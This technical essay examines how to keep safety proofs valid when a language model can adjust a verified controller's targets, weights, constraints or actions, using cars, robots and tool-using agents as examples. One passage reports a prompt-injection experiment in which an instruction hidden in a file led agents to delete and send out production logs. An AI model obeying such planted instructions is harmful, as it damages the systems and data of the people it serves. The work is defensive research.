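# Bounding how far a language model can move a formally specified controller

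## The controller, its proof and the language model

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a process into commands for it. Cruise control, for example, reads a car's speed and sets the throttle. For some controllers, engineers can prove mathematically that the process will stay within stated bounds. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. But language models can interpret a spoken request, or a scene for which no engineer wrote a rule. Some designs therefore combine the two, so that a controller with a proof issues the commands and a language model can adjust it only within fixed limits.

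Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is a car, a robot arm or software that ranks posts. The plant's state is the set of facts that, together with future commands, determines what happens next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state, compares it with a target and issues a command. The effect of a hill or a headwind shows up in the next measurement, so the controller can correct for it. The specification is a formal statement of what the plant and controller together must always or eventually do. A verified controller provably meets its specification, given a model of the plant and stated assumptions.

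### A car that has to stop

Take a car at speed v and distance d from a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 6 m/s². Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, work through nearly the same case, a car approaching a stop sign. (KeYmaera is a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion; engineers have used it on models of trains, aircraft and surgical robots.) A car that brakes at rate B stops after v/B seconds, and in that time it covers

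v · (v/B) − ½B(v/B)² = v²/2B.

With B = 6, the car can stop in time if d is at least v²/12. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is 33.3 m.

The states that satisfy d ≥ v²/12 form an invariant set under full braking, which means that a car that starts in the set and brakes fully never leaves it. While the car brakes, d shrinks at rate v, and v²/12 shrinks at rate 2v · 6/12, which is also v, so the difference between d and v²/12 stays constant until the car stops. Since d is never negative inside the set, the car never hits the obstacle. Proofs about more complicated control loops follow the same steps. The engineer finds a set that contains every starting state, shows that one pass through the loop keeps the system in it, and shows that every state in the set meets the specification.

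A real controller takes measurements at intervals, and the car may be accelerating in between. If the longest interval is ε seconds and the strongest acceleration is A, Quesel and colleagues allow a moving car to do something other than brake only when

d ≥ v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

For a car that can accelerate at 3 m/s² and measures every tenth of a second, the threshold at 20 m/s rises from 33.3 m to 36.4 m. The extra 3 m cover the distance travelled during a tenth of a second of full acceleration and the longer stop from the higher speed.

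A proof of this kind shows that if the assumptions hold, then every run of the model has the property. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car that begins braking 33.3 m from the obstacle hits it at about 11.5 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this car because its braking assumption fails. An error in the model can also make the proof worthless. Quesel and colleagues give a cruise control example in which the equations of motion rule out any speed above the limit. A faulty controller that always accelerates can then be proved safe, because the model excludes the failure. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) also define guarantees for AI systems relative to a model of the world, with a verifier showing that the system meets a specification under that model.

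### Kinds of guarantee

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as the car hitting the obstacle. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination. Formal methods researchers use "safety" in this narrow sense, while Dalrymple and colleagues, like most people who write about AI, use it for any important requirement. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property. A collision at a definite moment shows that the safety property has been violated, whereas no finite stretch of driving shows that the car will never arrive.

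Engineers can prove both safety and liveness for realistic controllers. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) does so for a model of the component that steers a car along a planned path in Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The safety proof shows that the car stays in a corridor towards the next waypoint and arrives with its speed within a set band. The liveness proof shows only that from any such state, with the car moving towards a waypoint ahead of it, some allowed sequence of commands reaches the waypoint, not that every one does. Ishii then compared the actual software with the model in simulation. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, 83.9% of the recorded stretches in the simpler simulator met all the proof's conditions, and all of those reached the waypoint.

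Stability concerns what happens after a disturbance. If a hill slows the car, a stable controller brings it back to 20 m/s. Input-to-state stability refines this by requiring that a bounded disturbance cause only a bounded deviation. Suppose the speed error e changes at the rate −0.5e + w, where w is a disturbance of at most 0.3 m/s². However w varies, the error eventually shrinks to about 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 m/s or less. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, propose treating a language model's mistakes as another such disturbance. This lets engineers reuse a mature theory, but only if something bounds the mistakes. Stability does not imply safety, because a controller can overshoot and hit the car ahead before settling at the right distance.

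*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee for software agents that act by calling tools such as "write" or "delete", with a file system as the plant. The guarantee is of the form "with 95% confidence, the chance of irreversible harm within ten tool calls is at most 5%". The 5% is a limit on the system's chance of causing harm, and the 95% confidence accounts for the possibility that the logs used to estimate that chance were unrepresentative by bad luck.

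### What a language model adds

None of the controllers above can act on a request such as "take it easy, my passenger is carsick". Talk2Drive, the open-source system used in the case study in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), transcribes a driver's speech, passes the text to a language model and turns the answer into a command that moves the vehicle. Language models are also attractive for handling unusual situations, because an engineer can write rules for some of these but will not think of all of them. The simulated scenarios in *SteerVLA* (2026), which presents a driving system built on a vision-language model, include construction sites, accidents ahead and jaywalking pedestrians.

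The gains from adding a language model can be large, and they depend on where in the system it is used. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a household robot that searches for objects. Combining a language model's knowledge of where people keep things with a standard statistical estimator cut the robot's planning and execution time in simulation by 62.7%. When the language model instead updated the robot's beliefs about object locations directly, the robot failed in three of five trials.

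### Why it cannot carry the proof

If the language model were the controller, a proof would have to cover its output for every input. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification has severe problems of scale and specification when applied directly to models this large. They recommend using the models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". Testing is not a substitute for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

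A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and small changes in wording can greatly affect its output. Cui (2026) found in *Rephrase Before You Act* that a robot model turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

The language model's output also arrives late. In *DrivingBench* (2026), a test in which AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla, the median time from a model's previous tool call to its next motion command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. A car at 20 m/s covers 98 m in 4.9 seconds, nearly three times its stopping distance. The delay is shrinking, though, and may be the easiest of these problems to solve. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that most earlier language-based planners make 2 or 3 plans a second and describes one that makes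 10. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, 2026) pairs slow language reasoning with a faster driving policy that has to tolerate out-of-date context.

The language model's output can be wrong. Samani and Atkeson cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 produced valid plans for 40 of 100 block-stacking problems and, when asked to judge plans, accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. Newer models do better, but a claim about every run requires zero errors, which no test score can establish.

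Finally, other people can manipulate the language model. In a file their agents would read, Baheri and Wei hid an instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, caused harm in 31 of the 39 episodes that contained the hidden instruction, and in none of the others. An error rate measured in ordinary use is little help against such attacks, because the attacker chooses the input.

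### A guarantee for every output

The solution is to make the guarantee independent of what the language model produces. A proposal is anything the model outputs to the control system, and the permitted set is the set of proposals or actions that an enforcing mechanism allows in a given state. The specification must hold for every sequence of proposals.

The car already has a guarantee of this kind. In one version of their controller, Quesel and colleagues allow any acceleration between full braking and full throttle while the distance condition holds; otherwise a moving car must brake. Their proof treats the acceleration as an arbitrary number in that range, possibly a different one at each measurement, so it applies whether the number comes from a language model, a random choice or an attacker. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) calls such a set of allowed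 behaviours a "control envelope", and verifying the envelope verifies every controller that stays inside it. The proof in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) also does not depend on how engineers build the everyday controller. In one run from that paper, a safety controller follows the everyday controller's commands for 4.15 seconds, then rejects the next one as unsafe and brakes at 5 m/s².

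The same reasoning works for probabilities. Let V_k(s) be the highest chance of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. Baheri and Wei compute it backwards from the end of the task:

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and P is the probability of each. The maximum stands in for the language model. No strategy can do worse, however it uses the history of the task, because it still has to pick some permitted action at every step. If each permitted action carries at most a 1% chance of disaster, for instance, ten steps carry at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. In practice P is unknown, so Baheri and Wei also take the worst case over all the probabilities that the logs cannot rule out.

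They write that "the certificate belongs to the *interface*, not the model." In their experiments, a certificate computed only for the well-behaved agent that generated the logs correctly put that agent's risk at zero, but an adversarial controller under the same certificate caused harm every time. The certificate that covered all controllers blocked 4.2% of the relevant state-action pairs, and the adversary caused no harm. With that filter in place, seven different controllers ran 1,050 episodes without an unsafe outcome. Without it, the worst of them ended 84.7% of its episodes unsafely.

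A weaker kind of guarantee bounds how often the language model errs. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that scores candidate actions and asks the user for help when more than one passes a threshold. Its designers calibrate the threshold on example instructions so that the right action passes with a chosen probability. This is useful when nobody can write a check for the right answer, for example when the robot must decide which of two bowls a user meant. But the probability depends on new instructions resembling the examples, and an attacker will write instructions that differ from them.

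The proof covers every output of the language model only if the brakes still deliver 6 m/s² and the language model has no route to the plant that bypasses the enforcing mechanism. That mechanism may limit a parameter, hand control to a trusted fallback (the Simplex architecture), or block or correct individual actions (shields and safety filters).

Anyone who builds or judges such a system has three questions to answer. The first is which parts of the original proof still hold when the proposals can be anything in the permitted set. The car's safety property survives, but a liveness property may not. In Baheri and Wei's tests, the smallest model, run without randomness, kept proposing a forbidden action and always halted safely without completing the task. The second question is how wide the limit should be. Baheri and Wei note that a filter permitting only "halt" always meets the risk budget,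 and they call it "safe and useless". The third is what harm permitted proposals can still cause. A car allowed any acceleration when far from an obstacle will not hit that obstacle, but a run of permitted proposals could still bring it to a standstill in the fast lane of a motorway.

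## Deciding what the language model may change

Anyone building such a system first has to choose what the language model can propose. This could be a target speed, the weight the controller gives to comfort, the distance it keeps from a wall, or the throttle command itself. The controller can be written as u = κ(x; θ), where x is the measured state, u is the command and θ is whatever the language model sets. Engineers usually prove a controller safe only for the value of θ in the design. A parameter is safe to expose to the language model only if the proof covers every value the model can give it.

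The braking car illustrates the rule. Its controller brakes when the distance to the obstacle falls to v²/2B, where B is the assumed braking rate. The proof does not depend on the driver's preferred speed, so a language model can set that to anything. B, however, must not exceed the rate that the real brakes deliver. If they deliver 6 m/s², any setting from 4 to 6 is safe, because a lower value only makes the car brake earlier. With B set to 8, a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking 25 m from the obstacle and hits it at 10 m/s. An engineer could therefore let the model set B between 4 and 6, as long as software clamps or rejects values outside that range.

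### Five interfaces, from loosest to tightest

**Interpreting instructions.** The language model translates a sentence into a formal object, such as a goal, rule or program, which other software then uses. This affects the specification, so the proof stays valid but may prove something the user did not ask for.

**Choosing targets.** The language model sets a destination, lane or speed, and the controller works out how to get there. A new target can violate the stability proof's assumption about where the system starts. If the target speed jumps from 20 to 30 m/s, the speed error immediately becomes 10 m/s, and a proof that allowed for starting errors of up to 5 m/s no longer applies.

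**Setting cost weights, gains or modes.** A gain determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error, so changing it affects the proof step showing that one pass through the loop keeps the system in the invariant set. Suppose a speed controller with gain k measures every 0.1 s and corrects at a rate of k times the error. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1k. A gain of 5 halves the error each time, but a gain of 25 turns an error of 1 m/s into −1.5 m/s, then 2.25 m/s, and the error keeps growing without limit.

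Modes add a further difficulty because the proof has to cover every order of modes as well as each mode. For example, a system might have two state variables, x and y. Mode A replaces x with 2y and sets y to zero, while mode B replaces y with 2x and sets x to zero. Either mode alone brings the system to rest within two steps. But if a language model alternates between them, starting with B from x = 1 and y = 0, it produces y = 2, then x = 4, then y = 8. Du and Chan found that researchers have mostly not analysed whether systems stay stable when a language model switches their modes.

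**Changing constraints.** A constraint is a limit the controller must respect, such as the edge of the road. Changing one can alter the specification or the allowances that let the proof apply to the real plant.

A language model that **proposes actions** supplies the command u. If that command goes straight to the plant, none of the original proof applies, but the whole safety proof can still hold if a safety filter checks the command first.

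### Does tighter coupling mean a weaker guarantee?

Du and Chan sort these interfaces into four pathways. An interpreter or estimator translates instructions, logs and other context into a goal or an estimate of the state. A supervisor sets the controller's parameters. A planner or coordinator breaks a task into steps, or divides it among several machines. An in-loop policy issues the control commands.

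They then group the published methods into three categories by what guarantee still holds. In Category A, the language model works at design time and engineers verify its output before deployment, so the classical guarantees apply in full. In Category B, it adjusts parameters while a certified controller keeps the inner loop stable. In Category C, it issues decisions or actions directly, and the guarantee is weak or rests only on tests.

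Their central claim is that the tighter the coupling between the language model and the fast control loop, the weaker the guarantee. They illustrate it with three systems. LLM4PLC writes code for industrial controllers, which engineers can verify offline. SayCan chooses skills for a robot every few seconds and has runtime checks. RT-2 outputs robot commands directly and has essentially no formal guarantee. Placing SayCan in the middle overstates its guarantee, because its check is a learned estimate of whether a skill will succeed, and nobody has proved the estimate correct.

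The claim describes much of the literature well, but it does not hold as a general rule in either direction. Quesel and colleagues' car controller and Baheri and Wei's filter for software agents both keep strong guarantees while taking actions directly from an untrusted source, the tightest coupling possible. Du and Chan's own review of multi-robot systems is also evidence against the claim. They credit a real safety guarantee today only to designs such as SwarmGPT, in which a language model proposes waypoints for a drone swarm and a filter corrects them. Researchers have rarely certified designs in which a language model assigns roles or changes which robots communicate with each other.

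At the loose end of the ranking, a language model used as an estimator can do more damage than its position suggests. In *LanguageMPC*, Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 decide which surrounding vehicles mattered to a simulated car. Their software set the data for the others to zero before passing them to the controller. Even a controller with a valid safety proof could hit a vehicle whose data had been zeroed, because the proof assumes that the measurements are right.

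Du and Chan accept part of this. They write that a language model could move into the fast loop if a certified filter monitored it, in which case the guarantee would come from the filter. Such tight coupling still requires a filter that runs at the speed of the control loop and has a trustworthy model of the plant. The filter also protects only the property its designers wrote into it, so one that stops a car from hitting anything may still let a language model make the car lurch back and forth.

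### Model predictive control

Many driving systems that include a language model use model predictive control (MPC) underneath. At each control step, the controller measures the state and uses a model of the car to predict the results of different sequences of commands over the next few seconds. It looks for the lowest-cost sequence that satisfies a list of constraints. It sends only the first command to the car, then measures again and repeats the calculation.

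Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, use a typical version. For each predicted moment, the cost includes

q_n·n² + q_v·(v − v_ref)² + q_α·φ²,

plus penalties on the commands. Here n is the car's distance from a reference line, v − v_ref is its speed error and φ is its heading error. The constraints keep the car on the track and its speed, steering and acceleration within limits. The numbers q_n, q_v and q_α are cost weights, which determine how much each kind of error matters relative to the others.

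Cost weights are attractive to expose because they only rank the plans that the constraints already allow. Suppose a car is 27 m from an obstacle, and its controller picks the speed v that minimises q₁(v − 25)² + q₂(v − 15)², where the first term favours progress and the second comfort. The braking constraint v²/12 ≤ 27 limits v to 18 m/s whatever the weights are. With equal weights, the cost is lowest at 20 m/s, so the controller picks 18. Weights of 9 to 1 in favour of progress move the minimum to 24, and the controller still picks 18. Weights of 1 to 9 move it to 16, which the constraint allows, so the controller picks 16.

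The standard proof that the controller always has a safe plan does not depend on the weights either. The engineer requires every plan to end in an invariant set, such as the states from which full braking still stops the car in time. At the next step, the rest of the old plan followed by one step of full braking satisfies all the constraints, so a safe plan still exists as long as the car behaves as the model predicts.

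The usual stability proof, however, shows that the lowest achievable cost falls from one step to the next. If a language model changes the weights, that cost can jump, so the proof has to be redone for changing weights. A weight of zero on speed can also leave the car standing still, because moving may no longer lower the cost.

A safety margin differs from a tuning parameter because it protects the car when the brakes fall short of the assumed 6 m/s². Suppose the controller has to stop the car m metres short of the obstacle, so that the constraint becomes v²/12 ≤ 27 − m. With m = 5, the top speed is about 16.2 m/s. If the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the car needs 26.4 m and stops just short of the obstacle. If a language model has set m to zero, the car travels at 18 m/s, needs 32.4 m and hits the obstacle at 7.3 m/s.

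Letting a language model change cost weights is safe only if every safety requirement is a hard constraint. In LanguageMPC, keeping a safe distance is itself a term in the cost, w(d − d̂)², where d̂ is the desired distance, and GPT-3.5 selects the weight w from a prepared list. If the desired distance is 10 m and the cost also includes a term d², which favours d = 0, the total cost is lowest at d = 10w/(w + 1). That is 8 m for w = 4 and 2 m for w = 0.25. Sha and colleagues present these soft constraints as a source of robustness, and in 125 difficult simulated scenes the car had 3 collisions, compared with 13 for the same kind of controller with fixed weights. All 3 occurred when a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead, the situation in which a hard constraint would have mattered most.

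### An on-board system that exposes both

Baumann and colleagues built their system for a one-tenth-scale car. One module uses a language model to check, from about two seconds of driving data, whether the car is doing what the user wants. If it isn't, a second module, MPCxLLM, prompts the language model to get new parameters for the model predictive controller (MPC). The language model runs on the car's computer and takes about 5.5 seconds to respond, while the MPC continues at its own rate.

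Simulation tests measured how well the car followed four instructions: stay far from the walls, hold 1.25 m/s, reverse at 1 m/s and drive less jerkily. With fine-tuning and written hints in its prompt, the small model Qwen2.5-7B reduced the error by an average of 52.2% compared with the default parameters. Without fine-tuning or hints, it reduced the error by 0.5%. When asked to make the driving less jerky, an even smaller model, Phi-3-mini, raised the typical acceleration from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s². The default acceleration limits are −5 and 5 m/s², so it had probably loosened those as well.

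It could do so because the list of adjustable parameters goes well beyond cost weights. Baumann and colleagues write that the MPC ensures safety and constraint satisfaction, but only five of the eleven parameters in their listing are weights. The other six set constraints:

- The track safety margin runs from 0 to 1.0, with a default of 0.45. The constraint applies to the car's reference point, so with no margin half the car could be over the edge of the track. In a published example, the user asks only for the car to reverse, and the model's answer also sets the boundary margin to 0.1.
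- The lower limit on acceleration runs from −20 to 0, with a default of −5. At 0 the car cannot brake. One of the hints in the prompt recommends bringing this limit close to zero for a smoother ride. At 5 m/s, changing it from −5 to −1 lengthens the stopping distance from 2.5 m to 12.5 m.
- The minimum speed runs from −2 to 5 m/s. Any value above zero forbids the controller to stop the car. In a test on the physical car, the model set both the minimum and the maximum to 1.5 m/s.
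- The remaining limits cover lateral acceleration, forward acceleration and maximum speed.

The MPC enforces whatever constraints it receives, but this is a much weaker guarantee than keeping the car safe. None of the four measures in the simulation counts collisions or departures from the track, so the results provide little evidence about whether enforcing the constraints keeps the car safe. A more cautious design would let the language model change the five weights and set the margin no lower than 0.45, but would not let it change the braking limit.

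### Decisions that become constraints

An older design lets the language model add a constraint. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a text description of a simulated three-lane motorway and prompted it to choose a lane. The choice became a constraint in the MPC, which planned the steering and acceleration for five control steps. If no plan satisfied all the constraints, the software reported this to GPT-4 and prompted it for another decision. If that failed too, the car stayed in its lane and braked.

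In five 300-step runs, the car had no collisions and averaged 34.3 m/s. An earlier language-model driver without such checks crashed in four of five runs. In a second experiment, on lane changes, an extended version had no collisions in 17 episodes. When Wang, Jiao and colleagues removed the emergency braking, the collision rate rose to 23.1%, so the other checks alone did not prevent collisions.

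Adding a constraint can only remove permitted plans. Those that remain still satisfy the original constraints, so safety holds as long as at least one plan remains. The engineer therefore has to prove that a plan always remains, or that the fallback works when none does. The emergency braking in this design does not meet that standard. The car decelerates at (v_e² − v_l²)/2g, where v_e is its speed, v_l is the speed of the vehicle ahead and g is the gap between them, less a small allowance. With speeds of 34 and 25 m/s and a gap of 20 m, the formula gives 13.3 m/s², more than an ordinary road car can deliver. It also ignores the vehicle behind.

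The lane choice also limits the collision constraint to vehicles in the chosen lane, so a proof would have to deal separately with the seconds in which the car is still partly in the old one. The proof would also have to assume that the predicted range of positions for each nearby vehicle always contains its true position.

Rejecting infeasible decisions can leave the car stuck, because the language model may keep choosing a lane that is occupied each time. *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an intermediate optimisation problem. When the language model selects a new task, the controller keeps the old task's constraints as hard limits and turns the new task's constraints into penalties in its objective function. The car moves towards a state in which the new task is possible, and returns to the old task if it can't reach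 that state. In simulated motorway traffic, the method completed every run safely, while versions that only passed on or rejected the language model's decisions often broke safety constraints or got stuck.

The proof therefore has to cover the old constraints. Atsuta and colleagues assemble each controller from a library of reusable components, such as lane keeping or keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. A full proof would have to cover every combination the software can assemble, and even eight optional components allow 256 combinations.

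### When the language model edits the specification

The most permissive option is to let the language model define what counts as safe. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, do this for a simulated car on roads with unknown friction. The safe set contains all states in which the car is within e_max metres of the centre line. A language model sets e_max to 3, 5 or 10 m based on the user's wishes. It also chooses an initial estimate of the road's friction and how much to trust that estimate and later measurements.

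The certificate works with Ψ, the probability that the car stays in the safe set over a fixed number of future steps, given its state and the current estimate of friction. Let 1 − ε be the required probability. In the simplest version, with time counted in control steps, the controller may issue a command only if

expected next Ψ − (1 − ε) ≥ (1 − a)·[Ψ − (1 − ε)],

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If the requirement is 0.9, a is 0.5 and Ψ is currently 0.98, the expected next value must be at least 0.94. The controller may use up part of the surplus at each step but never, on average, more than all of it. If Ψ starts above 0.9, its average over many runs therefore stays at or above 0.9.

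With this method, after requests for aggressive driving on icy roads, the car stayed within 3 m of the centre line 96% to 100% of the time, depending on which of five language models set the parameters. Two other controllers given parameters in the same way kept it there 39% to 68% of the time. When users wrongly said that the icy road was dry, the car with the certificate still stayed within 3 m 94% to 100% of the time, because measurements lowered the friction estimate from 0.82–0.90 to about 0.35.

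Wang, Deng and colleagues measured these percentages against a fixed limit of 3 m, which the language model could not change. The theorem instead uses whatever limit, e_max, the language model picked, and the users' requests in the experiment included "Reduce safety margin for faster results." With e_max at 10 m, the theorem guarantees a high probability of staying within 10 m of the centre line. A two-lane road is roughly 7 m wide, so a car could leave the road and still meet that guarantee.

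The friction settings weaken the guarantee in a less obvious way. The theorem holds for any sequence of friction estimates, right or wrong, because Ψ is a probability computed from those estimates. The language model can assign high confidence to an initial guess that the road is dry (a standard deviation of 0.05) and low confidence to the measurements (0.3). It then takes 36 measurements, about 7 seconds at the simulation's rate, to move the estimate halfway from the initial guess to the true value. During that time, the certificate may report that the car is safe based on a friction estimate that is wrong for the actual road.

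Some of the available settings also fall outside the theorem. Wang, Deng and colleagues tested each of the 36 combinations the language model can choose on three road surfaces (icy, wet and dry), 108 cases in all. In 71 of them, every controller's safety probability was below 0.3. They attribute this to starting conditions and safety requirements too strict for any controller to meet, which violates the theorem's condition that Ψ start above the required level.

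In a further experiment, the language model wrote the formula that defines the safe set. The formula should be positive when the car is inside the limit and negative when it is outside. The prompt requires a value of at least zero on the centre line and at most zero at each edge, but those three checks are too weak. One of the published outputs, exp(−|e|/e_max) − 1, where e is the distance from the centre line, passes all three but is negative everywhere except on the centre line, so as printed it defines a safe set with no width. Wang, Deng and colleagues report identical driving with all the formulas they tested, so this may be a misprint. The prompt also gives cos(πe/2e_max) as a working example. With e_max at 3 m, that formula gives the same value to a car 12 m from the centre line as to one on it.

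A safer arrangement keeps an outer specification that the language model cannot edit, such as staying within 3 m of the centre line, and lets the model choose only stricter limits. A car that stays within 2 m also stays within 3 m, so guaranteeing any permitted limit also guarantees the outer specification. The engineer still has to check that the controller can meet the stricter limit from the car's current state, and keep the old limit if it cannot.

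| Interface | What it exposes | What the engineer must prove first |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting instructions | The goal or rule given to the controller | The formal version passes verification; a person also has to check that it matches the request |
| Estimating the state | The measurements | Errors stay within the bound that the proof assumes, and no relevant object can disappear |
| Choosing targets | The destination, lane or speed | The specification holds for every target in the range and every jump between targets |
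| Setting cost weights | The ranking of permitted plans | Every safety requirement is a hard constraint and a feasible plan always exists; any stability claim covers changing weights |
| Setting gains or modes | The way the controller reacts | The system stays in a safe invariant set for every value, in every order |
| Tightening constraints | The number of plans left | A feasible plan or a working fallback exists for every combination |
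| Loosening constraints or margins | The allowance for errors in the model | The specification holds at the loosest setting, with the largest real error |
| Defining the safe set | The specification | Every definition that the model can produce implies a fixed outer specification |
| Proposing actions | The command itself | The filter keeps the system in an invariant set for every possible proposal, at the speed of the control loop |

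## Limiting the parameters the model can set

A safety proof that covers target speeds from 15 to 30 m/s does not guarantee safety if the language model can write 250 into the controller's memory. Software between the model and the controller therefore has to turn every output, including nonsense or a missing output, into a value that the proof covers.

### From the model's output to the value in force

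A range clamp replaces a proposed value p with

min(max(p, lowest), highest).

A clamp with limits of 15 and 30 leaves a proposal of 18 unchanged and turns 250 into 30. Clamps are easy to test and take almost no computing time, but they turn an absurd proposal into the most extreme permitted one. If the model drops a decimal point and writes 185 for 18.5, the car gets a target of 30 m/s, so it is often better to reject such a value and keep the old one. The software also has to reject "not a number", the special value computers use for undefined results. Every ordering comparison with it is false, so a check like "if the value is above 30, use 30" lets it through.

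Some limits apply to several parameters together. If two transmitters share a power budget of 40 and the model proposes 30 and 20, each value is acceptable alone, but their total of 50 exceeds the budget. Projection replaces a proposal with the nearest point in the permitted set, which here is 25 and 15. If the set has a complicated shape, finding the nearest point means solving an optimisation problem at every update.

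A rate limit restricts how far the value can move at once:

new value = old value + clamp(p − old value, −r, r).

Suppose the target speed can rise by only 1 m/s each second, and the controller accelerates the car at 0.5 times the speed error. A car that starts at its target speed then never falls more than 1/0.5 = 2 m/s below the target, even if the model's output jumps from 20 to 30 m/s. A stability proof that allows errors of up to 5 m/s therefore still applies.

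Smoothing mixes each proposal with the value in force. The usual form is an exponential moving average,

new value = (1 − β) · old value + β · p.

With β = 0.5, a target moving from 20 to 30 passes through 25, 27.5 and 28.75. This damps fluctuations in the model's output, but it barely restrains a model that outputs the same value repeatedly, because the target covers 97% of the distance in five updates. Smoothing also requires every value between two permitted values to be permitted. If a motor may run at 1,000 or 3,000 revolutions per minute but resonates at 2,000, averaging the two settings runs it at the resonant speed.

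When the model times out or returns something unreadable, most systems hold the last valid value. Du and Chan treat such a failure like a lost network packet, and the controller keeps using the old parameter until a call succeeds. A held value is still inside the range, so a proof that covers every permitted value in every state still applies. However, the value may no longer suit the conditions, as when a target speed chosen on a dry road stays in force after it starts to rain. Engineers can let the value expire and return to a cautious default, but that change of setting can itself be dangerous.

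### Stable settings, unstable sequence

Consider a plant with two state variables, x and y, which are both zero when it is at rest. The language model sets a parameter θ, which a clamp keeps between 0 and 1. The state changes at the rates

x′ = −0.1x + (1 + 9θ)y
y′ = −(10 − 9θ)x − 0.1y.

At the two ends of the range, the coefficients form the matrices

A1 = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] for θ = 0 and
A2 = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]] for θ = 1.

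For any fixed θ in the range, the state spirals towards zero, and the spiral shrinks by about 10% a second. Testing every setting separately would therefore reveal nothing wrong.

Suppose the state starts at x = 1, y = 0 with A1 in force. The spiral under A1 is √10, or about 3.16, times as tall as it is wide. A quarter turn takes π/(2√10) ≈ 0.5 s and brings the state to x = 0, y ≈ −3.01. If A1 stayed in force, the next quarter turn would bring the state back to x ≈ −0.91. If the model switches to A2 instead, the next quarter turn brings the state to x ≈ −9.05, y = 0, because the spiral under A2 is wide where the other was tall. Switching back to A1 then repeats the process. Each quarter turn multiplies the state's distance from the origin by about 3, a full turn of 2 seconds multiplies it by 82, and ten seconds multiply it by more than three billion.

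TalTech's lecture slides *Stability of Hybrid Systems* present the same pair of matrices multiplied by ten, which only makes everything happen ten times faster. The slide is headed "Stable + Stable = Unstable", and its last question is what students could change to make the system stable. One answer is to swap the two modes. If the system starts in A2 at x = 1, y = 0 and switches modes every quarter turn, the state shrinks to 30% of its size each time. Whether the state grows or shrinks depends on when the modes switch.

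The danger remains even if the language model is slow. The one in Baumann and colleagues' model car took about 5.5 seconds to respond. In this example, a change every 5.46 seconds, or eleven quarter turns, still multiplies the state by 1.8 each time. A model that reacts to what it sees could produce such a pattern by accident, and an attacker could look for one. The problem is much older than language models. Branicky (1993) analysed switching of this kind in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* and allowed for the mode being chosen by "some 'higher process,' such as a controller, computer, or human operator".

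The example also exposes a gap in treating the model's mistakes as a disturbance. Du and Chan offer a template rather than a theorem: if the loop tolerates bounded disturbances and the model's error is bounded, the combined system stays within a distance of its goal that grows with the error and with the time between calls. A clamp bounds the error in the parameter, but the template also needs a bounded parameter error to cause a bounded error in the command. A target speed meets this requirement, since a 10 m/s mistake with a gain of 0.5 changes the commanded acceleration by 5 m/s². A parameter that multiplies the state, as θ does here, doesn't meet it, because the same mistake changes the command more the further the system is from rest.

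### A common Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that falls as the system moves. The number is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit as the state gets farther from rest. Finding such a function proves that the system settles. For A1, V₁ = 10x² + y² works, since it falls at 0.2·V₁ per second. Under A2, V₁ can rise steeply. At x = y = 1, it equals 11 and rises at about 196 per second.

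A common Lyapunov function is a single V that falls under every permitted setting. If one exists, the model can change settings in any order and as often as it likes, because V keeps falling. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in their handbook chapter *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain how to search for one when each mode i is linear, with matrix Aᵢ. The usual candidate is V = xᵀPx, where x now stands for the whole state and P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive away from rest. The search is for one P that makes

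AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ

negative definite for every mode, which means that V falls from every state except rest. Standard optimisation software can solve this for a moderate number of modes.

They also report that a linear system is stable under arbitrary switching among a set of modes exactly when it is stable under free movement anywhere in the range those modes span. This makes the method useful for continuous parameters. If the matrix changes along a straight line as the parameter varies, as it does with θ, an engineer who finds a common function for the two end settings has also covered every setting in between.

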